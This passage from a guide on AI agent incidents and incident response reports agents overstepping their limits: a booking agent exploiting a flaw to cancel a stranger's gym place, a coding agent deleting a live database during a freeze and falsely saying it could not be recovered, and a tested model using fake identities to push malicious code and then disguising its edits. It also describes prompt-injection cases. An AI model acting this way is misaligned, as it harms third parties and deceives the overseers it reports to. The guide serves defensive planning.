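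Microsoft's taxonomy separates safety failures from security failures, and failures unique to agents from older ones that agents make worse. Security failures unique to agents include compromising an agent, impersonating one and manipulating the flow of work between agents. The older security failures include memory poisoning and ways of bypassing human approval. The safety failures include harms that ASD's ACSC does not list, such as an agent favouring some users over others when it shares out resources, an organisation losing knowledge because it has delegated too much, and users becoming emotionally attached to an agent.

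Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories after a year of testing deployed agents:

- compromise of the plugins, prompt templates and tool descriptions an agent loads
- goal hijacking, in which instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's aim
- agents gaining privileges by making false claims about their identity or role
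- visual attacks on agents that operate a screen, such as text too small for a person to read
- contamination of a long session by material planted near its start
- abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools
- disclosure of an agent's tools, prompt structure or approval rules

ASD's ACSC has no separate entry for visual attacks or contaminated sessions, so a team using the agencies' guidance should add both. Almost all the new categories involve an adversary, which is unsurprising because the evidence came from people trying to break in. Such tests provide little evidence about how agents fail when nobody is attacking them, and the safety half of the 2025 edition remains more useful for understanding those failures.

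Weak human approval is a problem with or without an attacker. In the tests, it was the weakness that the red team exploited most consistently, although Microsoft gives no figures. Reviewers who saw too many requests began approving them out of habit. Some harmful outcomes resulted from a series of small steps, none of which clearly needed review. Microsoft recommends using a fixed rule to decide when approval is needed, and writing the request from the actual tool call because the agent's own description may be misleading. Both measures would also help reviewers catch mistakes that no attacker caused.

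### The gym-booking agent

An Australian man named Andrew asked his AI assistant, the open-source agent OpenClaw, to book a place in a popular gym class. The agent was running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Willison (2026). Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the agent found a security flaw and used it to book classes months beyond the system's normal limit.

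Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked the agent whether it could move him to the top. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the agent's reply from the original report by ABC News, Australia's public broadcaster. The agent had found that the system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It "tested" this by cancelling the place of the person who was first in line, which moved Andrew up to third, and it could not restore that person's place.

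ASD (2026), the parent agency of ASD's ACSC, commented on 11 August, the day after the ABC's report. It linked the case to specification gaming and to the risks of ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries. Misread intent describes the case at least as well, because Andrew asked whether something was possible and the agent treated the question as permission to try it. ASD advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to approve their actions, especially when these may affect other people.

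Most people would consider booking a gym class low-risk. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) raises the question of what the user, Andrew, should have done differently, since few people would think to forbid hacking when booking a class. His agent needed a control that did not depend on his foresight, such as a pause before any action on someone else's booking. A task's risk depends on both what the user asks for and what the agent can access while doing it.

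### The deleted production database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, posted on X that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live production database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, during which nothing was supposed to change. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told him the data could not be restored, but he recovered it with Replit's rollback feature. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly and announced automatic separation of development databases from production ones.

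The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to delete live data. Separating the databases removes that permission during development, so it works even if the agent ignores its instructions. The false statement about recovery could have done further damage if Lemkin had believed it and given up. Operators should test restoring from a backup before giving an agent write access, and a person should decide after an incident whether recovery is possible.

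### AISI's test of July 2026

In July 2026 AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to break into. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools. It also turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity, to measure the models' full ability.

AISI's incident report (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs (about 8%). The breakdown by model follows from the institute's figures:

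| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

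AISI gives several causes, including a misconfigured prompt that in some runs led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope. Agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the misconfigured prompt explains only part of the result. OpenAI writes that the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named some systems that were off limits, but did not explain how they could use the internet. AISI had connected the test environment to the outside world, so no agent had to break out of it.

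The 8% rate is specific to this test. Most of the actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent, which left accounts and instructions that later agents found and reused, so the runs were not independent. The other five models had no incidents in their 44 runs, but this is weak evidence that they are safe. Even if those runs had been independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate of almost 7%.

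### AISI's simulated attacks of September 2026

In simulations that AISI reported on 28 September 2026, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

This fits poorly with OpenAI's description of Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it behaves more as its developers and users intend. In Astra's system card, OpenAI bases that claim on new tests in which Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model was significantly less likely to cause data loss or make unauthorised transactions in realistic workplace settings.

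Both sets of results can be right, because a model may behave better in office work and still go further in a cyber security simulation. Ability may also affect AISI's result, because a more capable model can carry out attacks that a weaker one would have to abandon. The comparison with earlier models is informative for buyers, but it isn't a general ranking of the models' safety.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra sometimes asked for permission in outside tests and then continued without receiving it. An approval step therefore has to block the action in software until a person responds.

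The two AISI results don't show how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary use. In July the institute gave agents a hacking task and open internet access, and removed filters that customers can't normally remove. The September result came from simulations, so it reflects the situations that AISI chose to build. Calculating an ordinary rate would require counting how often people use agents for everyday work and how often those agents exceed their authority. AISI says it can't tell how likely the July behaviour is in other contexts. It is also unsure whether, or when, the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Operators can still use the tests in a threat model, especially if their agent has a difficult goal, open internet access and no instructions about outsiders.

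### Security failure, engineering defect or alignment failure

Commentators disagree about what kind of failure these cases are, and each label points to a different party to fix them.

| Label | Supposed cause | Who must act | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security failure | A weakness that any attacker could have used | Owners of exposed systems | Find and fix vulnerabilities faster |
| Engineering defect | A missing check or a bad configuration | Whoever built the service or set up the agent | Add the check or correct the settings |
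| Alignment failure | A model that pursues its goal by unacceptable means | The model's developer | Change the training and test the result |
| Misuse | A person using the agent wrongly | The user | Give better instructions or restrict access |

Schneier treats the gym case as a security problem. He expects AI systems to find and exploit any vulnerability that exists, so he wants defences to improve quickly. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) calls the conduct in AISI's July test "genie behavior", a term that also suggests a fault in how the agent interprets requests.

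The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* emphasises an engineering defect in the booking software, which never checked that a cancelled reservation belonged to the person cancelling it. This check is standard in web development and would have stopped a curious human as well as an agent. Willison's statement that AISI "accidentally attacked other companies" in the July test similarly places responsibility on the tester.

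The argument for calling this an alignment failure is that a person who notices an unlocked door doesn't normally walk in and take somebody's belongings. Fixing one gym's software protects only that gym, whereas a model that leaves other people's bookings alone would protect every site it visits. But operators cannot retrain a rented model or confirm that its developer has fixed it. AISI used this label in October 2026, when it published a further analysis of "alignment failures" in its July incident.

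"Misuse" is the least convincing label for the gym case, because Andrew didn't ask the agent to exploit anything. The OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, nevertheless describes the agent as "used and misused". Counting his case as misuse may lead readers to conclude that suspending bad users would prevent similar cases.

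More than one label can apply to the same incident. ASD (2026) had already asked in July for model alignment, safety testing and security controls together, after OpenAI's agents accessed Hugging Face's systems during a test. In the gym case, the software's owner should add the ownership check first, because it takes little work and stops any agent or person. The agent's operator should require approval for actions that affect other people. Someone should also send the transcript to the model's developer, which otherwise may never learn that its model experimented on a stranger's booking.

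## Preparing for and handling an AI incident

Incident response means detecting a security failure, stopping it, repairing the damage and learning from it. Most of an operator's options depend on how it prepared. For example, an operator that kept no record of the documents an agent read will struggle to find the one an attacker planted. If nobody on duty has the authority to disable a tool, it will keep running until staff find someone who does.

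### What official texts require

In their 2023 guidelines, NCSC and CISA tell providers to treat security incidents as inevitable. Providers should plan for several scenarios and reassess those plans as the system and the research change. They should also train responders to deal with AI-related incidents, keep offline backups of critical digital resources and be able to restore a known good state. The agencies also ask providers to give customers high-quality audit logs at no extra charge. These logs matter most to an operator that rents a model, because the supplier may hold records that the operator can't create itself.

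The UK Code and EN 304 223 turn part of this advice into requirements. Developers and system operators "shall" create, test and maintain an incident management plan and a recovery plan for the AI system. System operators must also adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI and should make sure they can restore a known good state.

For agents, ASD's ACSC recommends controls that engineers have to build in advance, including automatic restrictions on an agent's permissions, and versioning and rollback, which let an operator return an agent to behaviour known to be good. The guidance also recommends quarantining any request to delete logs until a person approves it, which would have saved the firewall logs that the patching agent deleted for an insider. The agencies also tell operators to test their procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from an agent's compromise.

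### How SP 800-61 Revision 3 organises incident response

NIST first published Special Publication 800-61 in 2004 to help organisations set up incident response as a new function, according to Nelson. Revision 2, from 2012, described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. In April 2025 NIST replaced it with Revision 3, which treats incident response as part of an organisation's overall cyber security strategy and arranges the work under the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0.

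The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) gives examples of what each function means for AI:

| Function | Example for an AI system |
|---|---|
| Govern | Decide who may put new model weights into production |
| Identify | Keep an inventory of datasets, models, prompts and dependencies |
| Protect | Encrypt saved models and restrict access to the model's interface |
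| Detect | Monitor prompts, outputs and tool calls |
| Respond | Switch to a safe earlier version, limit use and revoke leaked keys |
| Recover | Rebuild or retrain from a trusted version and test it before relaunch |

Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, and the other three functions cover the incident. Lessons feed back into preparation through the "Improvement" category within Identify, so a team should update its threat model and monitoring as soon as it learns something, even if the incident is still open.

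Many AI plans still follow the older cycle. The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, a template for public agencies, uses five phases adapted from the earlier handling guide. The Coalition for Secure AI maps its advice to Revision 3 but sets out its workflow in the four old phases. An organisation with such a plan can keep it, but should check that it settles the Govern decisions, which are easy to miss under a heading as broad as "preparation".

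### What is still unsettled

In July 2025 the US AI Action Plan called for the government to add AI to existing incident response doctrine. It asked NIST, including its AI centre CAISI, to work with industry on standards and on technical capabilities such as "fly-away kits", portable equipment that response teams take to an incident. At the resulting workshop on 14 May 2026, Raunak and Cihon asked whether existing guidance was sufficient and whether AI incidents were different.

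In their abstracts in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), speakers differed on how well existing incident response works for AI. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services argued that AI incident response is "not a new discipline" but the same planning cycle applied to new assets and failures. Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, an agent security company, thought the cycle still applied but had a specific weakness in each phase. In his view, signs of an attack may appear only in the model's reasoning, and containment has to limit what an agent is authorised to do because isolating part of a network may not stop the agent. Recovery has to produce evidence for governance as well as repair the software, and investigations fail if nobody recorded the conditions needed to reproduce the event.

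The two positions are compatible. An existing team can keep its cycle and its chain of command, but it will need new logs, new ways to stop a system, and help from people who know the model.

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out the ten practices for agents that act without instruction. The agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy agents. On 2 November, NIST published its workshop report, Internal Report 8621, which it announced in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

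According to MeriTalk, the report warns that traditional response cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. Besides revising SP 800-61, NIST plans to set up a community of practitioners, which could run exercises, and to examine whether its log-management guidance needs to change. For now, operators have to combine the general edition of SP 800-61 with advice from other bodies.

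### The Coalition for Secure AI and In-Q-Tel compared

Two of those bodies, the Coalition for Secure AI and In-Q-Tel, have written detailed advice. The Coalition is an industry group within the standards organisation OASIS Open. In-Q-Tel, a US non-profit that invests in technology for the country's intelligence agencies, produced a guidebook in 2024. Brennen (2026) summarised the guidebook for the NIST workshop in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*.

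The Coalition for Secure AI focuses on attacks against LLMs, document-retrieval systems and agents. Engineers can directly use much of its guidance, which specifies log fields and containment steps for each type of system and includes sample playbooks for threats such as data poisoning and prompt injection.

In-Q-Tel defines an incident more broadly, as any undesirable or unexpected behaviour by an AI system that causes or could cause harm, with or without an attacker. Brennen cites a 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported incidents, of which 95% were unintentional. This is why In-Q-Tel included accidents. The figure is a poor guide to the current mix of accidents and attacks, however, because the cases ended in 2021, before agents were common, and victims may never detect or disclose an attack.

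In-Q-Tel says a response policy should cover nine topics, including who takes part, who decides, who is accountable, how staff verify and reproduce an incident, and how they preserve the chain of custody for evidence. The policy should also guide the choice between continuing to watch an attacker ("surveillance") and stopping them ("interdiction"). Watching may reveal more about the attack, but it is hard to justify while an AI agent is paying out money.

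In-Q-Tel's most useful idea is the short-term containment plan. Brennen writes that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong, so before deployment every system needs a plan for what to do with it in the meantime. Responders can use this plan before they have a diagnosis. The Coalition's playbooks also include containment steps, but each covers a type of incident, so responders have to recognise the attack before they know which playbook to open.

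The plan for the support agent could fit in a few sentences. If the agent pays out money wrongly, the on-call engineer disables its refund and credit tools without asking anyone. Staff then process refunds by hand. The tools stay off until a named manager approves turning them back on.

### Roles and severity levels

The Coalition for Secure AI makes an incident commander accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline. An AI engineer carries out the shutdown and leads the technical investigation. Communications staff write the public statements, and legal staff are accountable for them. Saul points out that the engineers and data scientists who know a model's history may never have worked on an incident response, so the response team should include them in its exercises and on-call rota.

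Under the Coalition's matrix, responders also consult legal staff before they take a model offline. That is sensible for a slow problem such as a biased ranking, but if an agent is making a wrong payment every two minutes, someone needs the authority to take it offline without consulting anyone first.

Severity levels decide who acts and how fast. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that AI developers' published safety frameworks don't share a consistent approach to escalation, and that no clear thresholds exist for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Each operator therefore has to set its own thresholds. The support agent's operator might use these:

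| Level | Condition | First response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent is moving money, deleting records or disclosing data wrongly, and can continue | On-call engineer disables the tools at once, then calls the commander |
| 2 | The harm has stopped, but nobody knows the cause | Commander decides within an hour whether to restrict the agent further |
| 3 | A wrong answer or blocked attempt caused no lasting harm | Team investigates the next working day and looks for repeats |

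Level 3 should include near-misses. The October practices define a "control near-miss" as an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one, as National Law Review explains. For example, an agent's failed attempt to make a forbidden payment shows the operator a weakness without causing harm.

### What to log

An investigator needs enough information to reconstruct what the model saw and did. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends recording, for each request:

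- the time, and the user or program that made it
- the full prompt and the full response
- the model's name and version
- the documents the system retrieved
- every tool call
- an identifier that links all the steps of one task

It also recommends keeping the history of the system prompt and settings. Logging the raw response is essential because running the same prompt again may not reproduce it.

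Lambros calls for capturing a "reproducibility envelope" before an incident. For the support agent, this would mean storing the model version, settings, prompts, retrieved text and tool responses together, so an investigator can replay a task under nearly the same conditions.

Comprehensive logs are expensive to store and hard to search. ASD's ACSC notes that long reasoning chains and repeated context produce very large files, and suggests storage-efficient methods that keep the critical information. One way is to store each retrieved document once and log its hash with every request that used it. Operators should set the retention period when they design the system, because text planted by an attacker may not take effect for weeks. They should also restrict access to the logs, since the prompts contain customers' data.

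### Detection and triage

Ordinary security tools monitor networks, devices and user accounts. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that, according to the workshop, these tools may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents. Participants wanted more records of the model's reasoning. Such records can help, but an operator shouldn't rely only on them.

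Business records are often a better signal than the agent's own logs. A sudden rise in refunds is suspicious whatever reasons the agent recorded, and the payment service can count refunds even if the agent's logs are incomplete. Other useful signs include unusual token use, tool calls in a new order and customer complaints. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the October practices also suggest canaries, which are decoys placed where an agent has no reason to go. An agent that touches one has gone beyond its limits.

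Under the same practices, organisations should set shutdown policies for cases in which a monitor stops working or someone tampers with it. For the support agent, an operator could suspend refunds whenever the refund counter stops reporting.

Triage means checking that an alert is real and deciding how serious it is. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests looking at how far the problem has spread, how it affects customers and any exposure to regulators. For AI incidents, Microsoft gives particular weight to who is affected and how, which traditional security metrics may not capture. For example, showing one customer's medical details to another may be more serious than issuing twenty wrong refunds.

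During triage, responders usually can't tell whether they face an attack, misuse or an agent acting without instruction, because an error such as a wrong refund looks the same in all three cases. They should record the incident type as unknown and contain the harm. Any legal notification period may already have started, so they should also call whoever tracks those deadlines.

### Preserving evidence

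The Coalition for Secure AI advises responders to make forensic copies before containment, including copies of the model's weights and any searchable document store. This delay can be expensive when an agent acts quickly. For example, if it issues 30 wrong refunds an hour at £80 each, taking half an hour to make copies before containing it would cost £1,200.

Responders can usually contain an incident without losing evidence. Disabling a tool doesn't change the logs, prompts or documents, so an engineer can disable it first and copy them afterwards. Rolling back or deleting a document store destroys its current state, so the engineer has to copy it first.

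An operator that rents a model can't copy its weights, but it can keep what it sent and received and ask the supplier to preserve the rest, including any record of a model update or a triggered safety filter. The supplier may have no duty to help unless the contract requires it. ExecutiveGov reports that participants at the NIST workshop called for stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities.

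If investigators use an LLM to read the logs, it could follow the planted instruction if the logs contain it. The Coalition warns that attackers may target AI forensic tools and suggests running them in isolation. Such a tool also doesn't need to be able to send messages or change records.

### Choosing how to contain the incident

At the May workshop, Saul described the choice as stopping an agent mid-task, rolling back a model or isolating a document store that other systems need. Operators also have other options. The speeds in the table are for a switch that engineers built and tested beforehand.

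| Choice | Speed | Evidence lost | Service lost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials | Minutes, though some tokens work until they expire | Little | Everything the agent does with them | Another agent may share the same key |
| Remove a tool | Minutes | Little | One function | The agent may get the same result with another tool |
| Filter inputs or outputs | Minutes for a known phrase, hours for anything broader | Little, if the filter keeps what it blocks | Some legitimate requests | An attacker can reword the text |
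| Roll back the model, prompt or documents | Minutes to hours; a hosted model depends on the supplier | The current state, unless someone copies it | Recent changes and data | The earlier version may have the same flaw |
| Switch the system off | Seconds to minutes | Working memory and unfinished tasks | All of it | It may leave transactions half finished |

When the harm comes through one function, removing that tool is usually the best first step. If responders don't know which functions an attacker can reach, they should revoke all the agent's credentials at once. Aqua replaced its keys gradually before the LiteLLM attack, which shows the risk of revoking credentials in stages.

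Filtering keeps the service running, but it is the least dependable option. The Coalition also lists reducing a model's "temperature", a setting that controls how much its answers vary. This may make the model more predictable, but it could still consistently follow a planted instruction.

RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026) argues that when the actor is a model, containment means correcting its behaviour. For most operators, this is the wrong goal in the first hours. They can't retrain a hosted model, and correcting the prompt may not stop the behaviour, but they can remove the model's access to money within minutes.

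### Finding the cause

In ordinary software, an engineer often finds a bug and fixes it. Microsoft says problematic AI behaviour can instead emerge from a combination of training data, fine-tuning, the user's context and retrieved documents, and an investigation may narrow down the factors without isolating one defect. Microsoft therefore advises organisations not to stall the process while waiting for certainty.

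The practical method is to replay the task many times and change one part at a time. If a planted document causes a wrong refund 70% of the time, a single replay has a 30% chance of missing the problem. Showing that failures are rare takes even more runs. If 20 independent runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure.

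Replays also require the same model. If the supplier has updated a hosted model since the incident, a clean result could reflect the update. NCSC and CISA ask providers to offer versioned interfaces, which let customers choose a particular version. An operator should use a versioned interface if one is available and ask how long the supplier keeps old versions.

### Recovery

Unlike many ordinary faults, poisoning survives a restart, because a backdoored model loads the same weights and an agent with a planted document reads it again. Responders have to replace the poisoned component with a version from before the poisoning began, so they need to keep backups for longer than poisoning is likely to go unnoticed. The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends tracking which user inputs enter training data, since an attacker's message could otherwise be used to train the next version of the model.

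Under the October practices, according to The Vanguard USA, operators should confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents. Agents should resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. At a small operator, one manager could read the test results and sign a record of the decision.

The Coalition recommends restoring service in phases with extra monitoring. An agent might at first only answer questions, then draft refunds for staff to approve, and finally issue small refunds itself.

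### An invented incident with a planted ticket

Suppose an online shop uses the support agent but hasn't yet made the payment service check refunds against orders. The agent searches a store of closed tickets, which the system updates every few minutes, to see how similar cases ended. It normally issues 8 refunds an hour. The payment service sends refunds out every two hours, at 09:00, 11:00, 13:00 and so on, and staff can cancel any it hasn't sent. All the numbers are invented.

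At 08:30 on Monday, an attacker opens a ticket and writes in it that the company now refunds every late delivery in full without checks. The agent closes the ticket, which is then saved in the store. From 09:00, the agent finds this text whenever somebody complains about a late parcel, and it issues 30 unwarranted refunds an hour, averaging £80 each. Some go to the attacker's accomplices and others to customers who only wanted to know where their parcel was.

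| Time | Event | Wrong refunds issued |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The wrong refunds begin | 0 |
| 10:00 | An alert fires because the agent has issued 38 refunds in an hour, above the limit of 24. Nobody opens it | 30 |
| 11:00 | The payment service sends out the first 60 wrong refunds. An analyst opens the alert and compares recent refunds with orders | 60 |
| 11:10 | An engineer restarts the agent, which has no effect | 65 |
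| 11:30 | The commander declares a level 1 incident. The engineer removes the refund tool, and staff cancel the 15 wrong refunds still waiting | 75 |
| 11:40 | The engineer copies the ticket store, logs and system prompt | 75 |
| 12:30 | The analyst finds that the agent has issued 10 store credits of £20 since losing the refund tool. The engineer revokes its payment credential, and staff cancel the credits | 75 |
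| 13:00 | Investigators find the planted ticket among the documents retrieved for 71 of the 75 refunds | 75 |
| 15:00 | Replays confirm the cause | 75 |
| 16:00 | The team restores Sunday night's copy of the store | 75 |
| 17:00 | The agent returns, but only to answer questions | 75 |

The store credits show why responders need to test containment. The agent still treated late deliveries as grounds for compensation and had another way to provide it. A test ticket sent at 11:35 would have revealed this almost an hour earlier.

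The four refunds without the planted ticket suggest a second problem. Each wrong refund produced a closed ticket, which entered the store as an example of how to handle a late delivery. In the replays, the agent issues a wrong refund in 14 of 20 runs with Monday's store and in none with Sunday's. When investigators delete only the planted ticket from Monday's store, the agent still issues a wrong refund in 6 of 20 runs. The team therefore restores all of Sunday's store and will add back Monday's genuine tickets after checking them.

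The time at which payments stop determines the loss:

| When payments stop | Wrong refunds issued | Sent out | Cancelled in time | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00, automatically when the alert fires | 30 (£2,400) | 0 | 30 | £0 |
| 11:30, as in the timeline | 75 (£6,000) | 60 | 15 | £4,800 |
| Just after 15:00, when the team confirms the cause | 180 (£14,400) | 180 | 0 | £14,400 |

Containing the incident before finding its cause saves £9,600. An automatic pause on refunds and credits, of the kind ASD's ACSC recommends, would have saved the remaining £4,800. False alarms would cause little disruption here. If staff take five minutes to process a refund, they can handle an hour's usual 8 refunds in 40 minutes.

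An attacker could avoid the pause by keeping to 16 wrong refunds an hour. The total would then be 24, which would not trigger the alert, and the company would lose £1,280 an hour. Before the agent issues refunds again, the company should therefore have the payment service check each refund against the order record. It should also have someone review customers' text before it enters the store.

### Reviewing the incident with CAST

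The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a blameless review within one to two weeks of resolution, in which people can describe mistakes without fear of punishment. The review should give every action an owner and a deadline. To find the underlying causes, reviewers can use Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), the companion to STPA that ASD's ACSC recommends. It treats a loss as a failure of control, by people as well as software, and proceeds in five steps:

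1. Define the loss, the hazard that led to it and the boundary of the system. List the events without judging anyone.
2. Draw the control structure as it was, showing who or what gave commands and received feedback.
3. For each controller, establish what it was responsible for, what it did, what information it had and why its action made sense at the time.
4. Look for causes that affected several controllers, such as poor communication, commercial pressure or gradual changes to the system.
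5. Recommend changes to the control structure and check later that they work.

In the refund case, investigators conducting a conventional review might identify prompt injection as the root cause and order a better filter. Investigators using CAST would also ask why the payment service sent the money. The service's designers had assumed that the agent checked each order, and the agent's designers had assumed that closed tickets reflected company policy. The analyst may have left the alert for an hour because most morning alerts were false. The engineer restarted the agent because restarting was the first step in the guide for every other system.

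Step 4 then shows that each part of the system relied on another to decide whether a refund was due. This supports putting the check in the payment service, a fix that reviewers could miss if they focused on the planted text.

Reviewers can interview the analyst and the engineer, but for the model they have to rely on logs and replays, because its explanations of its past actions are unreliable. CAST also takes skilled people several days or more, and it doesn't rank causes by importance. An operator might reserve it for level 1 incidents and near-misses that could have become level 1 incidents.

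### Evidence on readiness

The evidence on how well organisations are prepared is mostly expert judgement. Brennen writes that few organisations are ready to respond to AI failures, and Saul thinks organisations deploy AI faster than they update their response plans. Neither gives a figure. Both work with organisations that face these problems, so their views are worth hearing, but both also promote response planning as part of their jobs.

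More than 400 people attended NIST's workshop, and the gaps they described in monitoring, containment and evidence are consistent with this view. But they chose to attend an event about those gaps, so their accounts can't show how common poor preparation is.

An operator can get better evidence of its own readiness by running exercises. In-Q-Tel runs a 60-minute role-play in which a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detector that officials are using to judge a politically dangerous video. Such discussions reveal confusion about who makes decisions, but they don't test whether a switch works. The Coalition recommends quarterly discussion exercises and separate technical drills that measure response times. For the support agent, the most useful measure is the time from the first alert to the end of wrongful payments. In the invented case, this was 90 minutes for refunds and two and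 a half hours including store credits.

A plan probably exists only on paper if a reviewer finds any of the following:

- The person on call tonight can't disable the agent's tools, or has to find a manager first.
- Staff can't say how customers would get refunds while the agent is off.
- The logs contain the agent's answers but not the documents it read.
- Nobody has ever restored the document store or an earlier model version from a backup.
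- The plan tells responders to isolate the affected machine, although the agent works through cloud services.
- The contract with the model's supplier has no incident contact and doesn't cover access to logs.
- The engineers who maintain the model have never attended an exercise.
- Every exercise has ended in success, and none has led to a change in the plan.

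## Reporting and sharing an AI incident

After an AI incident, an organisation may need to inform a regulator, other likely victims and whoever can fix the weakness. Each report has its own timing, and making one doesn't replace the others.

- Legal reporting is compulsory. A law specifies the event, the deadline and the authority.
- Threat sharing is voluntary. An organisation sends information such as the wording of a planted instruction to a government agency or other companies, so that they can protect themselves.
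- Vulnerability disclosure means telling the developer or operator of a system about a weakness in it, even if nobody has exploited it yet.

If an attacker plants an instruction that makes an AI support agent leak customer records, the operator might report the leak to a data protection authority, send the instruction's text to CISA and show the agent's supplier how the instruction got past the filter. If the operator tells only the data protection authority, other companies that use the same agent remain exposed to the same attack.

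### The voluntary route in the United States

CISA's January 2025 playbook explains how to share information about AI incidents with the agency's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership with companies and other governments. Sharing under the playbook is voluntary and doesn't replace any legal duty to report.

The playbook grew out of two discussion exercises. CISA held the first in June 2024 at a Microsoft office in Virginia. The second, in September at the San Francisco headquarters of the data company Scale AI, simulated an incident in financial services. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the exercises went beyond conventional incidents to find opportunities to share information and ways for government and industry to work together.

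Organisations use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), an international labelling scheme, to say how far a recipient may pass information on:

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need it |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
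| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The labels are a convention and are not legally binding. If a company marks everything RED, CISA can't warn anyone else, so it may be better to put the attack technique in a GREEN document and the victim's details in a separate RED one.

The playbook has one checklist for observations worth sharing early, such as suspicious activity and new attack methods, and another for the details of a particular incident or vulnerability. Organisations shouldn't wait until they can fill in every field, because others may be able to block an attack before anyone fully understands it.

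CISA can use a report to warn affected organisations, share ways to detect the attack, publish advisories and help disrupt the attacker's infrastructure. It coordinates more closely with its partners when sharing information isn't enough, generally when an incident is severe, affects several organisations or needs a joint response.

Organisations outside the JCDC can use CISA's general reporting portal. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the agency introduced a more detailed form on 9 November. Organisations use it to state whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider. The form also uses MITRE ATT&CK, the counterpart of ATLAS for conventional cyberattacks, so that CISA can link related reports. Someone who reports a prompt injection should also name the matching ATLAS technique.

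### The MathGPT and Clearview AI examples

The playbook includes a completed example about MathGPT, a public web application that answered maths questions. The application used the language model GPT-3 to turn each question into Python code, then ran the code and displayed the answer. The table groups the facts of the case by the main subjects a report should cover.

| Subject | MathGPT |
|---|---|
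| Event | In January 2023 a user got the application to run code of his choosing |
| System | A web application that ran code written by GPT-3 |
| Technique | Direct prompt injection, after trying several wordings |
| Effect on confidentiality | The user obtained the application's environment variables, including its key for GPT-3 |
| Effect on availability | A program that never ended made the application hang |
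| Possible further harm | Someone with the key could have used up the owner's budget for queries |
| Discovery | The user told the teams responsible for MathGPT and Streamlit, the software it was built with |
| Response | The teams filtered certain prompts and replaced the key |

The system and technique entries are the most useful to other operators, because anyone who runs code written by a model can check whether that code can reach a key. The response entry shows that the repair was incomplete. Replacing the key made the stolen copy useless, but an attacker could still reword a prompt to avoid the filter. Running the code in an isolated environment with no keys and a time limit would address both harms.

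This case was also a vulnerability disclosure, because the user reported what he found. It can still count as an incident under CISA's definition if he had no permission to test the application.

The playbook's Clearview AI case involved a configuration error and no attack on a model. The facial-recognition company's code repository was misconfigured to let anyone register an account. In 2020 an outside researcher found production credentials there, along with keys to storage that held about 70,000 videos. Such access can let an intruder poison training data, so an ordinary configuration error can also belong in an AI incident report.

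### Legal protection for organisations that share

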